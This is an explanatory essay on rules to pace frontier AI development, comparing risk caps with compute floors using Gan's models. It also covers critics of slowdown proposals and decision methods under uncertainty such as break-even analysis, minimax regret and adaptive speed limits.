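Danger can be measured as a hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe would occur if it had not happened already. Hazards add up over time, and a total hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H). The AI Futures Project judges that an unregulated takeoff would carry a 75% risk of AI taking over, which is a total hazard of about 1.39. It thinks its cap could lower the risk to about 40%, a total hazard of 0.51. Dividing 0.51 among three companies over 18 months gives each company 0.95% a month, close to the 1% in the group's example. Over a 30-month takeoff, the average would have to be 0.57%. The group would allow more than the average late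 in takeoff, when the risk is highest.

Gan sets his cap at 1.6% a month per company, or 4.92% for all three. The calculation then goes as follows.

1. Without any safety research, the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month from being in use, enough to make a catastrophe within a month 94% likely. Safety research has to reduce this about 57-fold to meet the cap.
2. A 57-fold reduction is 5.84 halvings, because 2^5.84 is about 57.
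3. At Gan's assumed productivity, a month of safety research with the usual 5% of compute removes 8.3% of all later risk. Using all of the compute makes safety research only 2.74 times as fast, since he assumes that half of the progress needs no dedicated compute and the rest has diminishing returns. One halving then takes 2.94 months.
4. At that rate, 5.84 halvings take at least 17.2 months.
5. Takeoff may last at most 30 months, which is the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows.
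6. The company can therefore meet both limits only if safety productivity is at least 17.2/30 = 0.57 of the assumed value.

As a formula, with a for productivity relative to the assumed value,

minimum time = ln(unprotected hazard / cap) / (a × fastest learning rate)

The fastest learning rate is 0.236 a month in the example. Halving the productivity doubles the minimum time, whatever the company does.

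A company that puts all of its compute into safety research never develops the final model, so meeting the 0.57 minimum isn't enough. Gan therefore looks for a workable plan, in which the company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research. By then its compute has quadrupled, so it can follow its original development path with an eighth of its compute and use the rest for safety. This plan meets both limits if productivity is at least 0.69 of the assumed value, and it leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe even at that minimum. Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of the assumed value.

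Under the plan, customers get nothing for 30 months. If productivity is as high as Gan assumes, a less strict version needs only 7.5 months of safety research at the start and leaves customers 39% of compute during development. It loses about 4% of the value of five years of services, compared with 13% for the stricter plan.

How a company complies therefore affects the delay as well as the cost. At the assumed productivity, the cheaper plan delays each capability by 7.5 months. Under the same equations, a company that served no customers until the end of takeoff could meet the cap with a delay of about 4.5 months. A company that kept its customers' share unchanged and slowed down only when it reached the cap would be delayed by 12 months. Gan assumed this 12-month delay and set the cap to produce it. His simulations show how the delay grows when safety research is less productive than assumed.

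| Safety productivity, relative to the assumed value | Minimum time to meet the cap | Delay if unprotected models are as dangerous as before | Delay if full-speed risk stays at 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 0.5 | 34 months | 33 months | 25 months |
| 0.25 | 69 months | 76 months | 52 months |

The last two columns differ in how dangerous the unprotected models are. In the first, the models are as dangerous as before, so less productive safety research raises the risk of an unregulated takeoff, which reaches 94% at half productivity. In the last column, Gan makes the models less dangerous so that this risk stays at 75%. In both, halving productivity makes the delay about twice as long or longer, and the 12-month deadline fails.

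### Judgements behind the numbers

The example's main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, not measurements. Gan infers safety productivity from the group's view that its cap would reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, and he treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause. If the group had said 60% instead, the implied productivity would be less than half as high. Meeting the same cap would then take more than 31 months, so no company could stay within both limits.

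The level of danger matters even more if the cap stays the same. Gan cites surveys in which AI researchers' median estimates of catastrophic risk were 5% to 10%. If an unregulated takeoff carried a 10% risk and safety research still removed the same fraction of the danger each month, the final model's hazard would need to fall about fourfold instead of 57-fold, which would take six months of full-time safety research. At 5%, the companies would never reach the cap, and the rule would cause no delay. People who disagree only about the danger of AI can therefore expect very different delays from the same cap.

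A longer takeoff changes the results less. For a takeoff that would last 36 months without regulation, Gan refits the model and tightens the cap to keep the delay at a year. The minimum productivity then falls from 0.57 to 0.50, and the delay at half productivity rises from 25 months to 26.

The model also assumes that safety knowledge from early models keeps protecting later ones. If half of that knowledge were lost by the end of takeoff, the plan that starts with a year of safety research would need slightly more than the assumed productivity, rather than 0.69 times that level. Gan further assumes that companies obey the rules and that assessors can measure the hazard. In practice, assessors would be estimating the chance of something that has never happened, based on AI models that change every few months.

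Gan's papers are recent preprints. He used Claude to derive and check the algebra and to write the simulation code, and says he checked all the output himself. Anyone can redo the 17.2-month calculation by hand, but the simulated delays of 25 to 76 months warrant more caution until someone else reproduces them.

### Fixing the dates or fixing the risk

Gan compares the choice between compute rules and risk caps to a problem in environmental economics. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman compared taxing pollution with limiting it. A tax fixes what each tonne of pollution costs a firm, but the government can't be sure how much firms will pollute. A limit fixes the amount of pollution and leaves the cost uncertain.

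A compute rule fixes the dates at which capabilities arrive, regardless of the risk. If safety research turns out to be weak, floors of 70% and 25% cause the same delay as before, but the models are more dangerous when they arrive. In the same situation, a risk cap causes a longer delay because it keeps the monthly risk fixed.

The next table shows both effects in Gan's simulations, using floors he tuned to cause a 12-month delay. The risk without a rule is 75% in every row.

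| Safety productivity | Delay from floors | Risk with floors | Delay from cap | Risk with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 months | 16% | 12 months | 65% |
| 0.5 | 12 months | 40% | 25 months | 82% |
| 0.25 | 12 months | 60% | 52 months | 95% |

The total risk with the cap is higher than one might expect because the cap limits only the risk in each month, and the total can still grow if takeoff takes many more months. A 30-month takeoff could carry a 77% total risk without exceeding the monthly limit of 4.92%. A cap on total risk would prevent this, although companies would still need enough safety research to meet it before the deadline.

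The comparison is also unfair to risk caps in general, because it tests only one way of complying. The simulated company keeps the share of compute that serves customers unchanged and moves compute from capability research to safety only once it reaches the cap, so it does most of its extra safety research late. If the company instead starts with a year of safety research and then puts all spare compute into safety, the risk at the assumed productivity falls to 2% under the same cap.

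Compute rules can also backfire. If safety research achieved nothing, the floors would raise the risk by about five percentage points, because the world would spend longer with each dangerous model. Even then, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff would lower the risk by nearly five points, because the company would later pass through the most dangerous levels faster. A pause starting in month 15 would raise it by almost eight points. These results assume that the danger of training stronger models rises only in proportion to the speed of progress. If moving twice as fast were more than twice as dangerous, an early pause could be harmful because of the rapid catch-up afterward.

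The dates under a compute rule do not depend on safety productivity, but they still depend on the speed of takeoff and on how research responds to compute. Analysts have some evidence about those two inputs, so they can estimate the delay from a compute floor with more confidence than the delay from a risk cap.

### Safety research without a delay

Some safety rules would not delay new capabilities. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking extra safety compute from capability research with taking it from customers. If it comes from customers, capability research keeps its share of compute, so every new capability arrives on schedule.

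In the main example, customers lose about two months' worth of the services they would normally receive during takeoff. The company does more of the extra safety research early so that this work protects more of the later models. The risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the risk starts lower. Of the rules tested that also cut capability research, the best lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point.

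For some companies, though, customers would lose less if capability research supplied the compute. In Gan's model this happens when capability research uses more than about 64% of a company's compute, because a company that uses that much for research loses little time by giving some up. He reads Anthropic's accounts as showing that at least 73% of its compute spending goes to uses other than serving paying customers. The Tom's Hardware estimate for the first half of 2026 works out at 66%, just above the threshold. Both figures include some work that isn't capability research.

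A rule can also improve safety practices without affecting the pace if it leaves companies free to choose their research share. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to safety controls and audits but does not limit their speed. In Gan's model of racing companies, the accord causes no delay because each company gains as much from going faster as it did before.

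By contrast, the same model predicts a large slowdown if every company had to publish its capability findings immediately, since no company could get ahead. In practice, publication would lag, and foreign competitors could read the findings too. For that reason, the AI Futures Project would require American companies to publish only their safety research unless other countries joined an agreement.

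### Criticism of pacing proposals

Some critics think the proposed delays are too short. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, responds for the AI Futures Project to a second essay by Amodei, which says that the right choices can make the risks of AI "very small". Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter, so he expects it would also require international coordination. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China.

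This is largely a disagreement about what Gan calls safety productivity. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well, which suggests that another year of research would achieve a lot. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI helping them. Neither gives a measurement that could show which view is right.

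Zvi Mowshowitz raises a related objection in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He thinks Amodei has to believe that careful engineering and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, because otherwise Anthropic's strategy of building frontier models while setting a good example would make no sense. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's own standards far too low. If he is right, a rule that extended those standards to the rest of the industry would cause some delay without making AI safe.

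Other critics worry about the benefits a slowdown could postpone, among which IFP lists faster economic growth, scientific breakthroughs and new cures. An earlier proposal, the 2023 open letter, asked for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*, researchers including Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell objected that the letter concentrated on hypothetical future threats and ignored present misuse.

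Governments may also refuse to act. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's first essay, but that President Trump rejected a slowdown and China dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". Alberto concludes that a slowdown probably won't happen. A scenario in which every company obeys a floor from the first day of takeoff ignores this possibility. To turn its ten-month delay into a forecast, an analyst would have to estimate the chance that a government adopts the floor and how long adoption would take.

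The need for new legal authority could add to the wait. The AI Futures Project believes the American government could require pacing today with almost no preparation, though it accepts some of its proposals may need approval from Congress. A reader of its blog objects that no existing statute mentions compute allocation, frontier training runs or capability caps. The government would probably have to rely on emergency economic powers or the Defense Production Act, and nobody has used either to pace a technology. The reader adds that the Supreme Court has refused to let a president use the emergency powers to impose peacetime tariffs. If the objection is right, the floors would have to wait for a new law, and takeoff could be partly over before they applied.

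The AI Futures Project also criticises its own preferred option, a risk cap, because it relies on the judgement of assessors. Companies would press assessors for lower estimates, and a government could use the assessors' discretion to punish a company it disliked. It would be hard to prove that an assessor had been biased. Compute floors are less open to abuse, because an auditor can check a company's records of how it used its chips.

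## What can be quantified when the payoffs are unknown

Lawmakers who know how long a rule would delay AI still need to know how much benefit would be lost and whether the rule is worth it. Both depend on unknown payoffs: the value of the delayed AI and the harm the rule would prevent.

The length of the delay depends on the payoffs mainly through investment, because developers buy chips according to what they and their investors expect to earn. A 2% compliance cost won't change their plans if they expect enormous profits, but it could lead them to cancel a data centre if they expect barely to break even. A risk cap also makes the delay depend on the payoffs, because companies have to slow down more if their models are more dangerous. Apart from these two effects, an analyst can estimate the delay without knowing the payoffs. For example, a 30-day review holds up a training run by 30 days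 however useful the model turns out to be.

### Why the payoffs are hard to estimate

The economist Frank Knight introduced the distinction between risk and uncertainty in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), basing it on whether a case belongs to a group of similar cases. An insurer doesn't know whose house will burn down, but it knows roughly how many houses in a thousand burn each year, so it faces a risk. Knight used "uncertainty" for situations too unusual to belong to any such group, where there are no frequencies to look up. AI that surpasses human scientists would be one of these situations, since it would have no precedent.

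Knight thought that grouping many separate judgements could reduce even true uncertainty a little, because their errors partly cancel out. This helps a fund that backs hundreds of companies much more than a government deciding whether to slow frontier AI, because the government makes only a few such decisions and one of them could outweigh all the rest.

Records of past innovations are of limited help, because a few innovations account for most of the value. In 2000, the economists F. M. Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff examined eight data sets on inventions and innovations and found that the top 10% captured between 48% and 93% of total returns. An estimate of the average therefore depends heavily on which innovations are sampled. Suppose that 99 of every 100 innovations are worth 1 unit and the other is worth 1,000, so the true average is about 11. A random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance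 of including only small innovations, which would put the average at 1. If the sample includes one large innovation, the estimate is about 21. The value lost to a delay may similarly depend on a few innovations that nobody can identify in advance.

Writing about climate change in 2009, Martin Weitzman, whose comparison of taxes and limits Gan applied to pacing rules, argued that catastrophes cause an even worse problem. Suppose there is a 10% chance of losing 10 units, a 1% chance of losing 100, a 0.1% chance of losing 1,000, and so on. Each possibility adds one unit to the expected loss, so the total depends on how far the analyst extends the series. Weitzman showed that under some assumptions the expected loss is infinite and the cost-benefit calculation breaks down.

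William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that this result holds only under special conditions. The probability of a catastrophe has to fall slowly enough as its severity rises, and society has to be willing to give up nearly everything to avoid even a tiny chance of ruin. If there is a limit to what people would pay, the expected loss is finite.

Nordhaus's reply makes the calculation possible again, but the answer may then depend heavily on the limit the analyst chooses. The benefits of frontier AI could also have a heavy tail, since a small chance of extremely fast growth or a cure for most diseases could account for much of the expected value. An analyst who counts only the extreme harms or only the extreme benefits has largely decided the result in advance.

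### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a rule would delay frontier AI by 3 to 12 months, and each month of delay would cost society 0.1 to 10 units, where a unit could be any amount of money. The rule would also lower the chance of a 50-unit loss by 1 to 20 percentage points. These numbers are all invented.

The delay would cause a loss of between 0.3 and 120 units, and the lower risk would be worth between 0.5 and 10 units. The rule could therefore leave society anywhere from 119.5 units worse off to 9.7 units better off.

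Better research on delay would narrow this range, but not enough to show whether the rule is good or bad. If analysts established that the delay would be exactly 3 months, the resulting loss would still be between 0.3 and 30 units, a range one quarter as wide as before.

The next step is to find the break-even cost per month of delay, which is the rule's benefit divided by the length of the delay in months. The rule is worth adopting if a month of delay costs less than this.

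| Reduction in the chance of the loss | Break-even with a 3-month delay | 6-month delay | 12-month delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.17 units a month | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| 5 points | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.21 |
| 10 points | 1.67 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| 20 points | 3.33 | 1.67 | 0.83 |

Two of the figures, 0.08 and 0.04, are below the lowest possible monthly cost of 0.1, so the rule isn't worthwhile in those cases. In the others, whether it is worthwhile depends on the monthly cost. If a month of delay costs more than 3.33 units, the rule isn't worthwhile even with the shortest delay and the largest reduction in risk.

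Some delays are so short or so long that a rule can be judged without knowing how much harm each month of delay does. A rule that caused less than a day and a half of delay would do less than 0.5 units of harm even at 10 units a month, so the smallest possible benefit would justify it. Even the largest possible benefit would not justify a rule that caused more than 100 months of delay, because the harm would exceed 10 units even at 0.1 units a month. A 2% compliance burden might cause a single delay of four or five days, which would do at most about 1.5 units of harm. Such a rule would be worth adopting if it lowered the chance of the loss by just over three points, whatever the true monthly harm.

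### Break-even analysis in official practice

American officials already use break-even analysis when they can't quantify a regulation's benefits. They calculate how large the unknown benefit would have to be to justify the known cost, then judge whether it is likely to be that large. Federal agencies have had to compare the costs and benefits of major regulations for about forty years. *Unquantified Benefits* (2022), an article on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, points out that even economists admit they don't know how to put numbers on some important benefits.

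Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, has discussed a hypothetical rule that costs $600 million and is meant to prevent a financial crisis. If a crisis would cost $1 trillion, the rule breaks even by lowering the probability of a crisis by 0.06 percentage points. Officials may be able to judge that the reduction would be at least that large even if they can't estimate its exact size.

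The instructions for these analyses are in Circular A-4, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in 2003. OMB replaced it with a revised version in 2023, but that version was withdrawn in early 2025 (Cordes 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*), and the 2003 version is back in force. The circular applies to rules written by federal agencies, so it would not cover an act of Congress or a state law such as the RAISE Act. It could apply to rules that an agency wrote to carry out an act of Congress.

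An OMB memo says the 2003 version puts more emphasis on cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares rules by how much they achieve for a given cost. This method is useful for pacing because it doesn't require putting a value on delay or risk. Suppose one rule causes 3 months of delay and lowers the chance of the loss by 4 points, while a stricter one causes 6 months of delay and lowers it by 10. The stricter rule achieves more per month of delay, 1.67 points against 1.33. Choosing between them still requires a judgement about value, but a simpler one. The stricter rule's extra 6 points are worth 3 units, so it is better if each of its three extra months of delay loses less than 1 unit. Gan similarly reports how much service customers lose and how far the risk falls, without converting one into the other.

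Break-even analysis is most useful when the threshold falls outside the range that anyone finds plausible, but in the example it mostly falls inside that range. With a 3-month delay and a 10-point reduction in risk, officials would have to decide without any measurement whether a month of earlier AI is worth more than 1.67 units. The threshold also depends on how much the rule lowers the risk, which nobody has measured either.

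### Bounds instead of a single estimate

The economist Charles Manski objects to policy analysis that reports a precise number when the evidence supports only a range. He recommends starting with the range that follows from the weakest assumptions, then adding stronger assumptions and showing how much each narrows the range. Stronger assumptions make conclusions more precise but less believable, a tradeoff Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility.

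| Assumptions about the rule | Net benefit |
|---|---|
| The original ranges | −119.5 to 9.7 |
| The delay is 3 months | −29.5 to 9.7 |
| The delay is 3 months, and each month costs at most 1 unit | −2.5 to 9.7 |
| As above, and the risk falls by at least 6 points | 0 to 9.7 |

Readers can go down the table until they reach an assumption they don't believe. Someone who accepts the 3-month delay but thinks a month of delay could reduce the payoff by 5 units has to stop at the second row, where the rule could still be harmful.

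Bounds can also make analysts look more ignorant than they are. Suppose two rules lower the risk by the same amount, but one delays AI by 3 months and the other by 6. The first has a net benefit of between −29.5 and 9.7 units, and the second of between −59.5 and 9.4. The first rule is always better, by between 0.3 and 30 units, because each month of delay reduces the net benefit by the same amount under both rules, whatever that amount is. Comparing the two separate ranges would not reveal this, because they overlap, so analysts should calculate the range of the difference instead. An estimate of delay can therefore show which of two equally protective rules is better, even if nobody knows what AI is worth.

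The loss from delay and the harm from a catastrophe may also depend on the same unknown, the present value V of everything society would gain from advanced AI. At a discount rate of 4% a year, a three-month delay loses about 1% of V, and a one-year delay loses about 4%. If the catastrophe would destroy V, a rule that makes it one percentage point less likely gains 1% of V. A three-month delay is then worth it if the rule lowers the risk by more than about 1 percentage point, and a one-year delay is worth it if the rule lowers the risk by more than about 4 points. V cancels out, so the comparison doesn't depend on how much AI is worth.

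The discount rate then becomes the most important assumption. At 1% a year, the thresholds would be about 0.25 percentage points for a three-month delay and 1 point for a one-year delay. At 10%, they would be about 2.5 and 9.5 points. The thresholds would be lower if the catastrophe destroyed more than the benefits of AI, as human extinction would, and higher if society could recover and still enjoy most of those benefits.

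### Minimax regret

Lawmakers can't decide from Manski's ranges alone when a rule could be either good or bad. In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage suggested choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest, a method called minimax regret. Regret is the difference between the result of a decision and the result of the best decision one could have made with full knowledge.

If lawmakers adopt the rule in the example, the outcome could be up to 119.5 units worse than if they reject it, or up to 9.7 units better. Minimax regret therefore favours rejecting it.

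| Assumptions | Largest regret from adopting | Largest regret from rejecting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original ranges | 119.5 | 9.7 | Reject |
| The delay is 3 months | 29.5 | 9.7 | Reject |
| The delay is 3 months, and each month costs at most 1 unit | 2.5 | 9.7 | Adopt |
| The original ranges, but a catastrophe costs 1,000 units | 110 | 199.7 | Adopt |

The method doesn't need probabilities, but the decision depends on the ends of the ranges, which analysts usually know least about. In the example, the choice changes when the loss from the catastrophe passes about 573 units. People who disagree about whether the worst outcome is a serious accident or extinction will therefore get opposite advice, even if they all consider extinction very unlikely.

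Adding an option that nobody would choose can also change the advice. Suppose the delay is 3 months and only the best and worst cases are possible, so the rule either gains 9.7 units or loses 29.5. Lawmakers using minimax regret reject it. If someone then proposes a stricter rule that would gain 35 units in the best case and lose 60 in the worst, rejecting both rules could mean missing a gain of 35. The largest regret from the milder rule is still 29.5, so minimax regret now favours it.

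Manski has applied minimax regret to medical treatments, where it often leads to giving each treatment to some of the patients. If lawmakers could scale down the 3-month rule so that its costs and benefits shrank in proportion, the same reasoning would lead them to a version about a quarter as strong. Splitting patients also lets doctors compare the treatments, but lawmakers can't delay the frontier for some people and compare them with the rest, because there is only one world frontier.

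### Testing a rule against many futures

Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making to improve plans as well as choose between existing ones. Analysts run a model under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions and look for the conditions in which a plan does badly. They then change the plan to deal with those conditions and test it again. The goal is a plan that does acceptably in most futures, even if some other plan would do better in any given one.

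In a 2003 book, *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes tried this on long-term environmental policy. They favoured setting a target for reducing pollution and relaxing it if it proved too expensive to meet.

The rule in the example does worst when both the delay and the monthly cost are high. Lawmakers could add a clause that ends the rule once the delay reaches three months. Even if ending it early meant losing all the protection, the largest loss would fall from 119.5 units to 30. Reviewing the rule after one month and ending it if the monthly cost was too high would reduce the largest loss to 10. The best case would still be a gain of 9.7 units.

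A clause like this works only if regulators can observe the quantity it refers to. They couldn't observe the monthly cost of a delay even after the month had passed, because the value of the delayed AI would still be unknown. A delay of a few weeks would also be hard to detect in the Epoch Capabilities Index. A limit on how many days a review may delay each training run would be easier to enforce, because the regulator's own records would show when the limit was reached.

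The share of futures in which a rule succeeds depends on how the analyst spaces them, so it can't be treated as a probability. If the combinations are spaced evenly across the original ranges, the rule is worth adopting in only 7% of them. If the monthly costs are instead spaced by ratio, so that as many lie between 0.1 and 1 as between 1 and 10, the share rises to 40%. Both sets of futures use the same ranges, and robust decision making provides no reason to prefer either share. Analysts who follow this method use the futures to find a plan's weaknesses, which depend much less on the spacing.

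### Acting while learning

The four methods assume lawmakers decide once, with what they know today. Economists have also modelled decisions that society can revise as it learns more. In these models, part of the value of a delay is the information that arrives in the meantime.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) consider an economy that can switch from an old technology to a new one, sector by sector. The new technology improves faster but may turn out to have disastrous uses. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back. Society doesn't know whether there will be a disaster, but becomes more optimistic the longer none occurs.

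In one illustration, the initial probability of a disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. By Bayes' rule, 20 years without a disaster would lower the probability to about 8%, and 40 years to about 3%. The best plan in this illustration is to adopt the technology in the least dangerous sectors first and speed up later. Adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it grows by 3.8%.

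In the model, a better technology should spread more slowly because the harm grows along with the technology's abilities, and some of it is permanent. A permanent loss that grows at rate g has a present value of 1/(ρ − g) times the first year's loss, where ρ is the discount rate. At the model's discount rate of 4%, that multiple is about 71 at 2.6% growth and 500 at 3.8%. The future benefits also grow in value, but a short wait only postpones them. If the harm is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

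The model also assumes that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that this assumption is what makes waiting attractive. If harms come to light only through use, society can't learn about them by waiting. (Joshua Gans is not Li Gan, the economist who wrote the papers on pacing.)

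His model has two periods. Suppose that in each period, full adoption brings a benefit of 1 but does damage of 5 if the technology is harmful, and that the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without any learning, adoption is worthwhile if the probability of harm is below 20%. If society can learn by using the technology and can stop afterwards, adoption is worthwhile up to about 32%, because the first period works as an experiment. (Two formulas in Gans's 2024 draft appear to be misprinted, so these figures come directly from the payoffs he sets up.)

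The table shows how much of the technology society should adopt in the first period if the probability of harm is exactly 20%.

| How society learns | Adoption can be reversed | Best level of adoption at first |
|---|---|---|
| By using the technology | Yes | Full |
| By using the technology | No | Half |
| By waiting | No | None |

The three cases have the same benefits, possible damage and probability of harm, but the best policy ranges from full speed to a complete wait. Frontier AI probably involves both kinds of learning. Developers have found some problems only after many people used a model, and evaluators can find others in a laboratory. It is also unclear how much of AI adoption society could reverse. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers, but nobody can recall copies that users have downloaded.

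Both models are about how widely society uses a technology, not how fast developers make it more capable. A rule that delays only the public release of an AI model would reduce what society learns from using it, while the company could keep building more powerful models internally. According to Gans's argument, such a rule could leave society knowing less about the dangers of the next model than it would have without the rule.

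*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by doing and learning by waiting in one model that can describe development as well as use. A company chooses how far to scale up a technology over time and can't scale it back down. The company knows at least as much as the regulator, but it cares less about harm to others or gains more from success. The regulator doesn't know what the company will learn or exactly how its interests differ from society's.

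They find that no policy gives the regulator a better worst-case result than an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the company may have scaled up the technology by each date. The regulator sets the cap at the path it would choose, given what it knows, if it controlled the technology itself, and revises the cap as new evidence arrives. It charges the company nothing for staying below the cap.

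The reason is that the company is always at least as keen to go ahead as society is. If it chooses to stay below the cap, it must have learned something that makes caution worthwhile even by its own standards, so society gains from the slower pace too. The cap stops the company from going too fast while leaving it free to slow down based on what it knows. An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), shows that policies without this protection can fail badly. In the worst case, the company keeps becoming slightly more optimistic, always enough to continue but never enough to justify the danger to society.

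Regulators can also be expected to stick to a speed limit. A policy that a regulator would want to change later is less effective, because a company that foresees the change may speed up or slow down to influence it. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, among the policies with the best worst-case result, the adaptive speed limit is the only one that the regulator never has a reason to depart from.

Their result gives the form of the rule but not the speed. To set the cap, the regulator has to know how society would value each level of the technology if it turns out to be good and if it turns out to be bad, and has to start with a probability for each outcome. The guarantee covers uncertainty about the company, but the larger problem for frontier AI is uncertainty about society's payoffs, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The speed limits in these models therefore can't replace estimates of cost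 and benefit. Acemoglu and Lensman warn that the parameters that determine the best path are hugely uncertain.

### The case for stating probabilities anyway

Many decision theorists hold that a person can always state a probability, even without a record of similar cases, because a probability expresses how strongly the person believes something. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage developed this view between the 1920s and the 1950s. They argued that anyone who makes consistent choices under uncertainty is acting as if they had probabilities.

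Lawmakers make an assumption about the harm from delay even if they decline to estimate it. Rejecting a rule that would delay AI by three months and lower the risk by 10 points implies that each month of delay does more than 1.67 units of harm, while adopting it implies that each month does less. Critics can challenge this assumption much more easily when it is stated as a number than when an official simply weighs everything up and decides.

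Knight partly agreed. He wrote that whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference when someone faces a single isolated case, because people turn their opinions into something like a probability and act on it. He added that a person may also have a degree of confidence in that estimate, and that the uncertainty they feel combines the estimate with their confidence in it.

Methods that avoid probabilities still need similar judgements. Somebody has to decide that a month of delay could reduce the payoff by 10 units but not by 20, and the result of minimax regret depends heavily on that decision. On this view, it would be more transparent to state how likely each value is and calculate an average.

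Suppose the delay is 3 months, all reductions in risk between 1 and 20 points are equally likely, and the monthly cost is log-uniformly distributed between 0.1 and 10 units, which makes it as likely to be below 1 as above 1. The monthly cost then averages 2.15 units, so the delay costs 6.4 units on average, while the reduction in risk is worth 5.25. The rule loses 1.2 units on average, even though it would be worth adopting 58% of the time, because the rare high costs outweigh the more common low ones. If the monthly cost could not exceed 5 units, the rule would gain 1.5 units on average.

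Stating probabilities gives an answer, but the answer depends on an invented upper limit for the range. Supporters can reply that the other methods have the same weakness, and that people can at least see from the calculation what they should be arguing about. Critics can reply that an official report would probably present the average as a finding and explain the choice of range only in an appendix.

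Scoring can show whether someone's probabilities deserve trust. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it an 80% chance scores 0.04, and one who gave it 30% scores 0.49. Over many questions, this rewards people for stating the probabilities they believe.

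Forecasts of a safety rule's payoffs are hard to score. If a forecaster puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and none happens, the forecast could have been right or far too high. If one does happen, it may leave no one alive to score the forecast. Estimates of the value of getting AI a month earlier can't be scored at all, because society never sees both what happens with the delay and what happens without it. Forecasters can build a track record on questions that get answered, such as how long a review will take or how fast compute will grow, but skill at those questions may not carry over to estimating the value of a technology that doesn't exist yet.

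Official practice in the United States accepts both approaches. The 2003 circular allows break-even analysis when an agency can't put a dollar value on a benefit, but OMB also requires formal probability analysis for rules that affect the economy by more than a billion dollars. Anthropic spent about that much on research compute every 30 days in the first half of 2026. A federal agency that proposed a 30-day review before each training run might therefore have to publish probabilities for the costs and benefits, even if its analysts believed those probabilities were unknowable.
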